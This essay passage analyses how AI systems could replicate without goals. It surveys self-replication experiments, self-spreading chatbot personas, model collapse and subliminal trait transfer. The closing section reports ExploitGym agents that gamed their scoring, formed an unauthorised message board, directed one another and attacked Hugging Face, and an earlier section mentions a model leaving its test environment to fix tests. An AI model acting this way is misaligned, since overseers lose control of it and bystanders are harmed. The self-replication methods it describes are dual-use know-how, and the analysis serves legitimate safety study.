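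So replicators are not always too rare to arise by accident. But Phoenix and Drexler only need a premise about free-range machines, and the soup supplies the equivalent of everything such a machine needs except a short copying loop. Replicators become rarer very quickly as the surroundings supply less, because each additional byte that has to be exactly right makes a BFF replicator 256 times harder to find. If 20 bytes had to be right instead of three, a computer testing a billion random strings a second would need more than 10³¹ years to find one.

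The experiments give little direct evidence about ordinary software. A modern program may be millions of bytes long, and a few random changes are more likely to crash it than to turn it into a different working program. Operating systems normally stop one program from overwriting another, and they don't join stray pieces of data together and run the result. In BFF, by contrast, every string is a valid program, meaningless bytes do no harm, and each string regularly gets a chance to overwrite another.

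Both systems still give reason to be wary of estimates of how rare replicators are. Avida's designers knew one way to write a replicator and greatly underestimated how many others existed. Anyone who calculates the chance of an accidental replicator by multiplying the odds of each part in a known design could make the same mistake, as could, in principle, anyone who relies on the list of five abilities for grey goo. Nobody can check such an estimate by testing billions of faulty nanofactories, as computer scientists could for Avida by testing billions of programs overnight.

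## Carrying the argument over to AI without goals

The self-copying programs that arose from random code had no goals. Many AI systems also have no goals, although they are far larger and may contain extensive knowledge about computers and people. Such a system could still take part in runaway replication if its surroundings kept copying it or the text it works on. Whether this could happen by accident depends on which abilities the system already has of those needed for replication, and on whether anyone has a reason to add the rest.

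### What "without goals" can mean

In one sense, an AI system has no goals if it answers and then stops. Drexler's favourite example is machine translation. In his 2018 London talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described a translation system as a mathematical function that turns one string of characters into another. It might draw on chemistry, history and human psychology to translate a difficult passage, but it does nothing between texts. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes a similar account of Google Maps by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. Karnofsky calls such a program a tool, whereas an agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result.

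In another sense, a system has no goals if talk of its goals is only a manner of speaking. People say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20°C because this quickly predicts what it will do. Almost anything can be described this way. In economic theory, a decision-maker is rational if its choices are consistent with maximising some quantity. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system that never acts passes this test. So does one that acts only once, since a single choice can't contradict another.

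Language models are a harder case. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate characters with plans and motives, although OpenAI had trained the 2020 model only to predict text. If another program carries out whatever the model writes, an imitated plan can have the same effects as a real one.

Drexler thinks people see goals in AI too readily. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), an issue of his newsletter, he attributes this to the fact that every intelligence people knew before AI came from biological evolution. Strange Cities' *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* calls his rejection of comparisons between AI and humans a cornerstone of his thinking.

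Even if he is right, AI systems could still replicate. The ARPANET updates of 1980 had no goals in either sense, yet they filled a national network. Suppose an email's wording leads an AI assistant to copy the whole email into its replies. If each affected assistant writes to 20 people, and one in ten of them has an assistant that responds in the same way, the reproduction number R is 2. At one in 25, R is 0.8 and the email dies out. Each assistant stops after answering a message, but the loop continues through the mail system.

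Goals matter more when a system meets an obstacle. A system pursuing a goal may search for a way around it, while a system without goals gets past only if its surroundings happen to contain a route, or if copying errors and selection produce a variant that can.

### Whether grey goo would need AI

Some people on online forums reverse the comparison and argue that grey goo would itself require AI. A machine copying itself outdoors would have to find energy, move around, identify, mine and refine chemical elements, make and assemble parts, and copy its blueprint. It would also need a way to choose what to do next. A simple machine would soon run short of an element it needed, or people would pick it up and scrap it. Only an intelligent machine could defeat people permanently. If so, grey goo is a problem of controlling AI, and any solution to that problem will also prevent grey goo.

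Supporters of the argument use an example that suggests the opposite. A machine is instructed to walk 1 km west, make one copy of itself and repeat. Radiation deletes the "k" in "km", so the machine makes a copy every metre. If walking took up most of its time, it now copies itself up to a thousand times as fast, without being any more intelligent.

Viruses and bacteria also spread without intelligence, and mirror bacteria would too. A computer virus can get into thousands of machines by repeating one fixed trick that its author worked out. Freitas and Merkle found that a wide variety of mechanical, biological and software replicators need at most between 10² and 10¹² bits for their descriptions. They thought the human genome might compress to under 10⁸ bits, a hundred to a trillion times less than they expected a human-level intelligence to need.

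The forum argument is more plausible about human extinction than about disasters in general. People would fight back and might eventually defeat a replicator with a fixed set of abilities, but the argument's supporters accept that unintelligent replicators could still be catastrophic. They also assume that people would have time to respond, and Freitas's grey dust would give too little time, with only a few hours' warning.

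### Drexler's AI services

Drexler discussed AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee, but didn't write up his ideas in full until the late 2010s. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the report in January 2019. In it, he disputes a common picture of the danger, in which a single AI agent keeps getting better at rewriting itself until it is far more capable than the people who built it.

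Drexler proposes thinking about services instead. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, in a limited time and with limited resources. Examples include translating a book, designing a bridge and driving a car to an address. He calls the full collection "comprehensive AI services" and includes the service of developing new services. He argues that the collection as a whole could do anything an all-purpose agent could do, without any part of it having to do everything.

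He argues that if AI can gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, it can do the same for AI research, which consists of human tasks. One program might search for better network designs, another might choose training settings, and a third might run tests. By 2018, he said, automated systems were already better than people at designing some neural networks. The technology as a whole improves without any system modifying itself. A finished translation service, for example, doesn't have to include the tools for developing translation services.

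The argument resembles his case for nanofactories, but he doesn't make the comparison in the 2018 talk, which mentions nanotechnology only in passing. Readers of his work did. The blog Thinking Complete (2019) saw "clear parallels" between his preference for nanofactories over self-replicating machines and his preference for services over a self-improving superintelligence. Bayesian Investor, a blog that reviewed the report, also drew a nanotechnology analogy and attributed his earlier change of mind to worries about grey goo. A step-by-step match is therefore an interpretation of his work:

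| Step | Molecular manufacturing (2004) | AI (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| What people need | Goods from a fixed factory with outside supplies and instructions | Bounded tasks, done with limited time and resources |
| What people fear | A self-contained machine that forages and copies itself | A self-contained agent that pursues open-ended goals and rewrites itself |
| Why nobody needs to build it | The extra abilities make a worse factory | Services can do the same work and are easier to develop |
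| Whether it could arise unintended | No, because it is too complicated | Perhaps, and the conditions need more study |

However, the dangerous ability in the 2004 argument was self-copying, while in the 2019 argument it is self-improvement. A service can be bounded in time and purpose and still be easy to copy. Drexler counts easy copying among the advantages of AI, since a machine can download a skill like mathematics that takes a person years to learn. Even if his case against self-improving agents is right, it doesn't show that services can't spread.

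His preferred method of training offers some protection against copying errors. In his example, self-driving cars send their experience to a central developer, who trains new software, tests it and distributes it to the whole fleet. If a million cars share what they learn, and the developer promptly corrects each new error, a particular car has a one in a million chance of being the first to meet that error. As with Merkle's broadcast architecture, cars don't pass their own faults on to other cars, but a mistake in the master copy reaches all of them.

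Drexler drew more modest conclusions about AI than about factories. In 2004 he wrote that nobody had an incentive to do the engineering a runaway replicator would require. In 2019 he found the practical incentives for self-modifying agents "surprisingly weak", but he expected somebody to build general-purpose agents anyway unless others actively prevented it, and he saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* says he expects someone to do it "if only for the lulz" (for fun) and hopes that AI services will by then be good enough to help people contain the result, a hope that depends on timing, much as Freitas's defensive shield did.

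### Five abilities in software

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology lists five things grey goo needs: mobility, a shell, control, metabolism and fabrication. These have rough equivalents in software, but an AI model by itself has none of them. It is a large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until a host computer loads it and gives it an input. Left on a disk, it has an R of zero, like a fabricator outside its factory. But people seldom use a model by itself, and the programs they put around it supply much of what it lacks.

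**Movement**, the ability to reach other computers, is missing by default because the model's output goes only where the surrounding program sends it. Developers add network access because an assistant that can search the web, send messages and run commands is more useful than one that can only give advice. In his talk, Drexler warned of "some nasty scenarios" if somebody gave a money-maximising learning system open-ended access to the internet without checks. A self-copying piece of text needs less access, since mail systems and shared documents already carry text from one assistant to another.

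**Protection** against accidental damage comes from the host, because storage devices correct errors and owners keep backups. By default, nothing protects a copy from people, since an administrator can delete it or switch off the machine. But owners look after software they find useful, and Drexler observes that software can best avoid being discarded by providing valuable services without disrupting its own operation. An unwanted copy would share some of this protection if nobody could tell it from a wanted one.

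**A self-description** could be either the model's weights or a prompt, the text that instructs it. A running model can't normally read its own weights, but they are available if the developer publishes them or if the surrounding program can open the files that hold them. Drexler mentions a Google language network with 137 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 274 gigabytes, or 2.2 × 10¹² bits, which is slightly above the top of Freitas and Merkle's range for replicators. Sending them over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about six hours.

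A prompt of 1,000 characters is about 8,000 bits, and the host computer needs it in readable form to use it. If thousands of computers already run the same model, copying the prompt is enough to turn one assistant into a duplicate of another. The host supplies almost everything else, as a cell does for a virus.

**Resources** are mainly computing power, electricity and money. The host supplies the first two for as long as somebody pays. A stray copy of a large model would need specialised processors that few ordinary computers have, while a stray prompt would use processing time that its host had already bought. An AI has no money by default, but people may give it some, because an agent that orders supplies needs a way to pay. Drexler writes that AI systems typically acquire resources by providing services that people value, or by theft or fraud.

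Suppose a copy earns $10 a day more than it costs to run, and setting up another costs $500. Each copy can then pay for a successor every 50 days. If people shut down each copy after 40 days, R is zero. If they take 120 days, each copy pays for two others and R is 2. This works even if the copies don't want money, as long as somebody has programmed them to reinvest it.

**Construction** is the hardest of the five for a molecular machine and the easiest for software. Computers routinely copy files and start programs, and many data centres automatically start extra copies of a busy service. Drexler lists this among the differences between AI and living things, since organisms have to be born and develop, while new AI systems come from downloaded files. An AI system lacks only permission, such as a password that lets it start programs on another machine, and people grant that permission to systems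 that manage servers for them.

To replicate, a nanofactory would need machinery that nobody has built, whereas an AI system would mostly need permissions, and one careless setting can grant several of them at once. An agent that looks after a company's servers may need network access, passwords, the right to copy files and a budget for that one job. Multiplying five small probabilities gives a reassuring answer for a nanofactory, but it would badly underestimate the risk for an AI system because the permissions are often granted together.

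Even with all five abilities, a system without goals has no reason of its own to start copying itself, so something else has to trigger it. The trigger could be a user's instruction, a fault in the program that starts new copies, or text like the email described earlier. A developer can therefore reduce the risk considerably by requiring a person to approve each new copy, as long as such text can't spread by some other route.

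A runaway of this kind would still depend on computers that people build, power and own. It would not be "free-range" in Phoenix and Drexler's terms, although the prepared surroundings it needed would now cover much of the world.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Phoenix and Drexler's third premise was that manufacturers gain nothing by adding the dangerous abilities. Gwern argues that nearly everyone gains by adding them to AI, because users want results rather than advice. For example, most people who ask for directions want to reach their destination, preferably without having to drive.

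Part of the argument is about speed. If people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, then even infinitely fast AI can speed it up by a factor of no more than

1/h

If human checks take up half of a process's time, speeding up the AI's part can at most double the overall speed, and if they take up a tenth, the limit is ten times. The better the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Gwern notes that a high-speed share trading firm that kept many people in the loop couldn't make a profit. A similar change happened in chess when people played in partnership with computers. At first the players chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders, but by about 2007 many games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

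Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to calculate and when to consult a database should do better than one that can't. An agent can always imitate a tool by taking no outside action, so in principle it need never do worse, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Much of what this second argument counts as action has little to do with replication. A translation model that concentrates on the important words in a sentence is making a choice in Gwern's sense, but unlike consulting outside software or the internet, that choice doesn't connect it to another computer. The argument about speed therefore matters more for the five abilities, because it gives owners a reason to let systems act without asking.

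One reply is that plenty of software has stayed passive. Nobody seems to want a spreadsheet that acts on its own, for example. Another reply is that most of a system's intelligence may come from a model that learns by making predictions from fixed data, with only a small program around it to carry out actions. This design may well make agents easier to control, but it gives little reassurance about copying, because the small program holds the passwords an agent could use to copy itself.

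Drexler's reply concedes a good deal. When a questioner at the 2018 talk suggested that agents might be more useful, he answered that "agents are great" and that the question was what kind and for what scope. He expects people to use agents for driving and even for battlefield tactics. For larger decisions, he thinks they will ask for options and choose among them, because strategy unfolds more slowly and leaders don't want to give up power. This reasonably answers the point about speed, since h matters little when decisions aren't urgent. It also defends his claim that people don't need open-ended, self-modifying agents, but not the claim that nobody gains by giving AI systems network access, money and permission to start programs.

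Some people would also find an open-ended agent worth having. An owner who wants money and doesn't much mind how an agent gets it might prefer one that needs no supervision. In the 2019 report, Drexler says that humans may well build money-maximisers, and that such agents present "particularly difficult problems".

Two other pieces argue that a tool could become more like an agent without its developers planning it. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources at hand. The most powerful of those resources is the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. This applies to requests for ambitious plans, not to requests for a translation, and a person still has to accept the plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that training AI systems to be more effective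 tends to make them more driven, whatever the engineers intend. Its examples include an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If that tendency is general, it also undermines Phoenix and Drexler's fourth premise, that the necessary abilities don't appear unless somebody designs them. But persistence at a task isn't the same as copying, and the developers in such cases had already given the model tools to act with.

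### Processes that no single agent drives

In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described dangers that don't depend on any one system having a goal. He called them robust agent-agnostic processes. They are agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter much which people, firms or machines carry them out, and robust because others take over if one drops out.

Critch's main example starts with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that some companies let it manage their staff directly, and competitors have to do the same or lose business. Automated companies then trade more and more with one another, faster than people can follow. Each step makes sense to the company that takes it. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland, and nobody can stop them. Critch tells versions of the story in which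 different jobs are automated first, to show that the outcome doesn't depend on the order.

The story involves a loose kind of copying, in which the practice of handing decisions to software spreads from company to company. If each company that adopts the practice pushes an average of 1.2 others to adopt it, it spreads until no companies are left to adopt it. Making one company's software perfectly obedient would have little effect on how many companies adopt the practice.

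Critch's process differs from the accident that Phoenix and Drexler ruled out because people knowingly take each of the early steps. Governments could also interrupt it by changing the rules for every company at once, as they do with many kinds of pollution. But his story weakens any argument that a system is safe because no part of it has a dangerous goal. Phoenix and Drexler's argument has the same gap, since it doesn't cover a self-supplying network of harmless factories.

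Drexler had made a similar point in 2019, writing that an economy full of AI services would tend towards self-preservation, better technology and more resources even if no system in it had those aims. He called these tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant turns towards light, and argued that mistaking them for a will would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem. That is a fair point, but such tendencies can still do harm without a will behind them, as when an ecosystem overruns a farm.

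He also accepted that connected services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and that blind evolution could shape it. He thought this would be easier to handle than a hostile, self-modifying agent, because developers can test stable parts separately and abandon combinations that misbehave. They can do that when one developer controls all the parts, but in Critch's story the parts belong to competing companies, and a company that abandoned a profitable combination would lose business to those that kept it.

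## What has spread through AI systems since 2024

Since 2024, researchers have reported copying of whole models, of the text that instructs a model, of errors and traits in training data, and of behaviour that one agent picks up from another. Researchers set out to produce the whole-model copying, so it wasn't accidental. The other cases are closer to accidents but harder to interpret, since systems that run on the same model often behave alike even if none has influenced another. If a thousand chatbots share an odd habit, that is replication only if they picked it up from one another, and each may instead have got it from the model they have in common.

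### Whole models

Researchers test whether a model with access to tools can get a working copy of itself, or of another model, running somewhere else. This is harder than copying a file of weights, which any computer can do.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai published an early test of AI self-replication in December 2024. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, the researchers gave two models software for operating a computer and told them to copy themselves. A model from Meta produced a working copy in five of ten trials, and one from Alibaba did so in nine. In one version of the test, the model also had to instruct its copy to do the same, which could have started an endless chain of copies.

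Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote 86 tasks to test separate parts of self-replication: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, starting a copy on a new machine and keeping it running there. They tested five leading models in 2025 and found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models passed many of the tasks and were improving quickly. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

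That is a generous measure. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which passes one half when p is only about 7 per cent. A model with a 7 per cent chance at each of four stages, and one attempt at each, would complete all four about once in 40,000 tries. (A real replicator could often try a stage again.) In a later report on trends, which covered seven models, AISI found them good at obtaining computing power and weak at copying themselves onto it and staying there.

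Models have since improved quickly on tests that combine the steps. Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, told models to break into another computer on a test network and start a copy there. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the best success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. The best performer, a Claude model, can't access its own weights, so it installed Qwen, a model anyone can download, instead of copying itself.

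Palisade had also deliberately put weaknesses into its network. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly". As far as he knew, nobody had got a language model to copy itself to another machine outside a laboratory. He also thought that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would get the model detected.

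Smaller models would be easier to move, and some could run on cheap household devices. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, investigated this possibility in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published on 12 October. In the study, models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. In a simplified test, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence.

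The test network consisted of eight simulated Android devices with deliberately weak security. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. With 744 billion parameters, GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, because the small models couldn't have continued it. Tom's Hardware therefore concluded that Anthropic had not shown a small model replicating by itself across consumer hardware.

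A network of eight machines is also too small to show whether the reproduction number R is above 1. Copying has to stop once every machine has a copy, so the average number of new copies per copy over the whole trial is below 1 however capable the model is. To estimate R, researchers would need a network large enough for several generations of copying before the targets ran out.

In a separate test, a model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. It did better when it had notes from the previous attempt. Digital Trends reports that its success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. Centrum.cz's Czech report, *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, puts the improved rate at 61 to 84 per cent. If each copy made two attempts and everything else worked, a rise from 45 to 84 per cent would take R from 0.9 to about 1.7 without any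 change to the model. These notes would let an AI replicator inherit what earlier copies had learned, whereas the C-shaped clusters of frog cells couldn't pass on their better shape.

The researchers also bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a single copy of a 26-billion-parameter model across all of them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take 43 minutes. Centrum.cz puts the time needed to get a new copy running at 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a replicator to take days to double.

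At that speed, much would depend on how often people unplug their TV boxes. Suppose a copy on 15 boxes needs three days to set up a successor and stops working if it loses any box. If s is the chance that all 15 boxes survive three days, and the copy keeps making successors for as long as it lasts, then

R = s / (1 − s)

If 2 per cent of boxes drop out each day, s is 0.98⁴⁵, or about 40 per cent, and R is about 0.7. If only 1 per cent drop out, s is about 64 per cent and R about 1.7. R would be higher if a copy could replace a missing box, and lower if it had trouble finding 15 new boxes for each successor.

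Even a large outbreak would have little computing power. Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report, describes the study's estimate for a network the size of Kimwolf, a real collection of more than two million hijacked devices. Such a network could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with the combined power of about 40 H100 data-centre chips. The researchers call this form of AI "digital slime mold". It would be slow but hard to shut down, because it has no central point to switch off.

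Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, states this more firmly, saying that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. GLM-5.2's level refers to its success in a simplified test, and real devices vary in how well their makers have secured them. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Ordinary malicious programs have copied themselves for decades, although they can't work out how to use an unfamiliar device, which the small model often did.

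In every one of these tests, researchers told the models to replicate, so the copying was built in. The results are good evidence that models are becoming more able to replicate, but they don't measure how often a model would start copying itself without being told to. The more likely accident is that somebody releases a self-replicating program on purpose and, like Morris in 1988, misjudges how far it will spread.

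### Prompts and personas

Text is far easier to copy than a model, and researchers have deliberately made instructions that pass from one AI agent to another.

*Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, predicts how a whole agent might spread in this way. Its example is OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into an agent. A few text files give each agent its character and instructions, while the model usually runs elsewhere. The agent could therefore spread by copying only those files, provided that each copy still had access to a model. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and doesn't consider such agents a likely threat to human survival. Relying on an outside model makes the agent easier to copy, but the company that runs the model could cut off every copy it recognised.

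Adele Lopez reported something closer to an unplanned case in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong. She was looking into people who developed strange beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In many of the accounts she found online, a chatbot took on a named persona that spoke in spiritual terms, often about spirals and awakening, and the user came to see it as a conscious partner. Most of these cases began with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in the spring of 2025.

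Some users then posted prompts, which Lopez calls "seeds", meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Users also saved texts, which she calls "spores", meant to revive their own persona in a new conversation or on a different model. A complete cycle would run from a chatbot to its user, then to a public post, and then to another user's chatbot. The chatbot needs no network access of its own, because people do the copying.

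Nobody at OpenAI set out to build a persona that spreads, but the seeds were meant to be copied, whether the user or the chatbot thought of them. It's also unclear whether the personas had a goal, since one that says it wants to survive may only be imitating something that does. Selection could favour such statements anyway, because a user who believes that a persona wants to live has more reason to post its prompt.

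Lopez's essay is weak evidence that this copying sustains itself. She collected public posts, mainly from Reddit, and people who post about their chatbots aren't typical users. The posts show that people published seeds, but not how many readers tried them, how often a similar persona appeared, or how many of those readers then published a seed themselves. Suppose 1,000 people read a post, ten try the prompt, five get the persona, and one in ten of those five posts a new seed. Each post then leads to an average of 0.5 new ones (R = 0.5), and the chain dies out. If readers were three times as likely to try the prompt, R would be 1.5 and the chain would grow, but a forum could be full of seeds in either case.

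A simpler possible explanation for the similarity is that the personas arose independently from the same model. Millions of people were using it, and conversations about consciousness could have led it to the same themes each time. Lopez's dates fit this explanation at least as well as they fit contagion, since so many cases began with one model within a short time. Better evidence of contagion would be an unusual feature that appeared in one seed and then only among people who had used that seed or its descendants. Researchers trace disease outbreaks in the same way, by following mutations.

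### Errors and traits in training data

Model output can also spread more slowly, through training data. A model writes text, people publish it, and a developer later collects it from the web and trains a new model on it. An error can pass from model to model this way without anyone noticing.

The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" looks like an example. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, The Conversation, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s, printed in columns, where "vegetative" appeared in one column beside "electron" in the next. The software that digitised them apparently read straight across. The phrase turned up decades later in papers by Iranian scientists, probably because scanning electron microscopy is a real technique and the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By 2025, Google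 Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which AI models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. The older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't produce it, but GPT-3 often did, and it persisted in later models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The likely source was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use.

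The phrase spread without a goal and without anyone designing it to spread. But its persistence doesn't mean that R is above 1, because each new model could have learned it from the same old web pages rather than from anything an earlier model wrote. For the loop to sustain itself, each paper with the phrase would have to lead to at least one more through the models trained on it. A total of 22 papers gives no sign of that. Human readers can also break the loop. In this case they noticed the phrase, and publishers issued a retraction and a correction.

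Errors in general could still accumulate if models learned mostly from other models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested an extreme case. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train the next model, and repeated this for nine generations. The text became steadily worse, a deterioration called model collapse. One passage began with medieval church towers and by the ninth generation had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

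Part of the cause is simple sampling. If a fact appears once in every 1,000 examples and a model writes 1,000 examples for its successor, the fact has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The successor then can't learn it, and neither can any later generation. Variety shrinks for the same reason. When a simple statistical model estimates the variance of some data from a sample of M numbers, the standard estimate is on average 1 − 1/M times the true value. After n generations, each trained only on the one before, the expected variance is down to

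(1 − 1/M)ⁿ

of the original. With samples of 100 numbers, it falls to 37 per cent after 100 generations.

The loop behaves differently if developers keep the old data. In Shumailov and colleagues' own experiment, keeping a tenth of the original data in every generation made the damage much smaller. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, comparing two policies in a simple mathematical model. Let E be the error that one generation of training adds. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, the error after n generations is n × E, which grows without limit. If each generation's data joins all the earlier data, the error is at most

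E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64E

however many generations follow. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its errors have less and less influence. Their experiments with language and image models agreed with this.

The second policy is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly remain when new ones appear. The error stays bounded under this policy, but it may not go away. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed mathematically that if artificial data makes up a fixed share of the total, even a small one, adding more data of the same mix may stop improving the model.

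In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) described how one language model can pass a preference to another through data that appears unrelated to it. They told a model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the second copy answered "owl" more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before the training. A tendency to give harmful answers also transferred this way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

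The transfer depends on the two models having the same starting weights. The instruction or training that gives the first model a trait also slightly changes how it writes everything else. Training the second model to imitate that writing moves its weights towards those of the first, and because both started from the same weights, the second model tends to acquire the trait too. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. The effect usually disappeared when the two models came from different families.

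The experiment involved no goal of spreading, and the model could not choose numbers that would carry its preference. But the researchers planted the trait and arranged the transfer, and their main tests covered only one step, from a teacher to a student. Outside the experiment, R would be the number of later models trained on one model's output, multiplied by the share that acquire the trait. If 20 later models were trained on the output, and one in 50 both had the right starting weights and picked up the trait, R would be 0.4.

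Later work suggests that the transfer is easy to interrupt. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a small number of places in the data where models with different preferences would have written different things. Rephrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. Text on the web is edited by many people and mixed with text from many other models, which should weaken the effect further. A company that repeatedly trains each new version of a model on the previous version's output would be more exposed.

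### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Behaviour can also spread among agents while they are running. The largest known case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security exercises. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

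These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests AI systems, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents given such targets looked for ways to cheat the scoring program, and one of them set up the board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. They shared ideas, and some began assigning work to others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the founding agent, when its budget was running low, handed its accumulated work to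 a newer agent with more resources. That successor sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the successor.

The attack grew out of this cheating, as the agents looked to Hugging Face for information about how the scoring worked. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly took part.

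A course of action spread here, rather than the agents themselves, which OpenAI had started. The board grew from one member to more than 50 in a few hours, which looks like an R well above 1. Members may have recruited new members, in which case growth would speed up as the board got larger. Or each agent may have found the board on its own, because it ran on the same model as the others and was stuck on a similar exercise, in which case growth would depend on how many agents were running. The evidence partly supports both explanations. Agents did recruit and direct one another, but many joined after OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. Nobody can work out a reliable R from this, and the agents could in any case recruit only others that OpenAI had already started.

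Activity fell sharply after 11 July, as many agents reached the end of their runs and the attack produced little of use to them. By the next morning, all the central coordinators the investigators had identified were gone. In 2021, Critch described a kind of process in which others take over when one participant drops out. That had happened when the founding agent passed on its work, but doesn't seem to have happened on the same scale at the end.

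People disagree about whether to call the episode an accident. The programmer Simon Willison called it an "accidental cyber-attack" on his weblog, which is right in the sense that OpenAI planned neither the message board nor the attack. The agents, however, planned a great deal. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

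Another view is that the agents did roughly what their training had rewarded. Training rewards models for getting a passing score and for not giving up, and about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators call "highly persistent". One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. OpenAI had said in an earlier presentation that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. The habit appeared in separate runs, so it probably came at least partly from the model.

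Some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others, which a wish for a high score doesn't explain by itself. These volunteers may have had little to lose, since the agents who recruited them often chose ones with little budget left and told at least one that it had already lost any chance of a valid score. Training in cooperation could plausibly explain the rest of their willingness, but this is unconfirmed because the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

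The two views are compatible. OpenAI could have built in persistence and cooperation by rewarding them in ordinary tasks, without intending them to lead, separately or together, to an attack on another company.

The attack isn't a clean case of AI without goals, though, because each agent had an objective, tools for pursuing it and, in some cases, enough budget to work for days. Many of them also adopted a shared aim that went beyond their own exercise. Unlike the ARPANET updates of 1980, these agents looked for ways round obstacles. The attack is evidence that agents with narrow, temporary goals can produce large joint action that nobody asked for. It provides much less evidence about a translation system that stops after each text.

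The evidence about motives also needs some caution. There was far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise it. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that it may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably or made their coordination look more impressive than it was.
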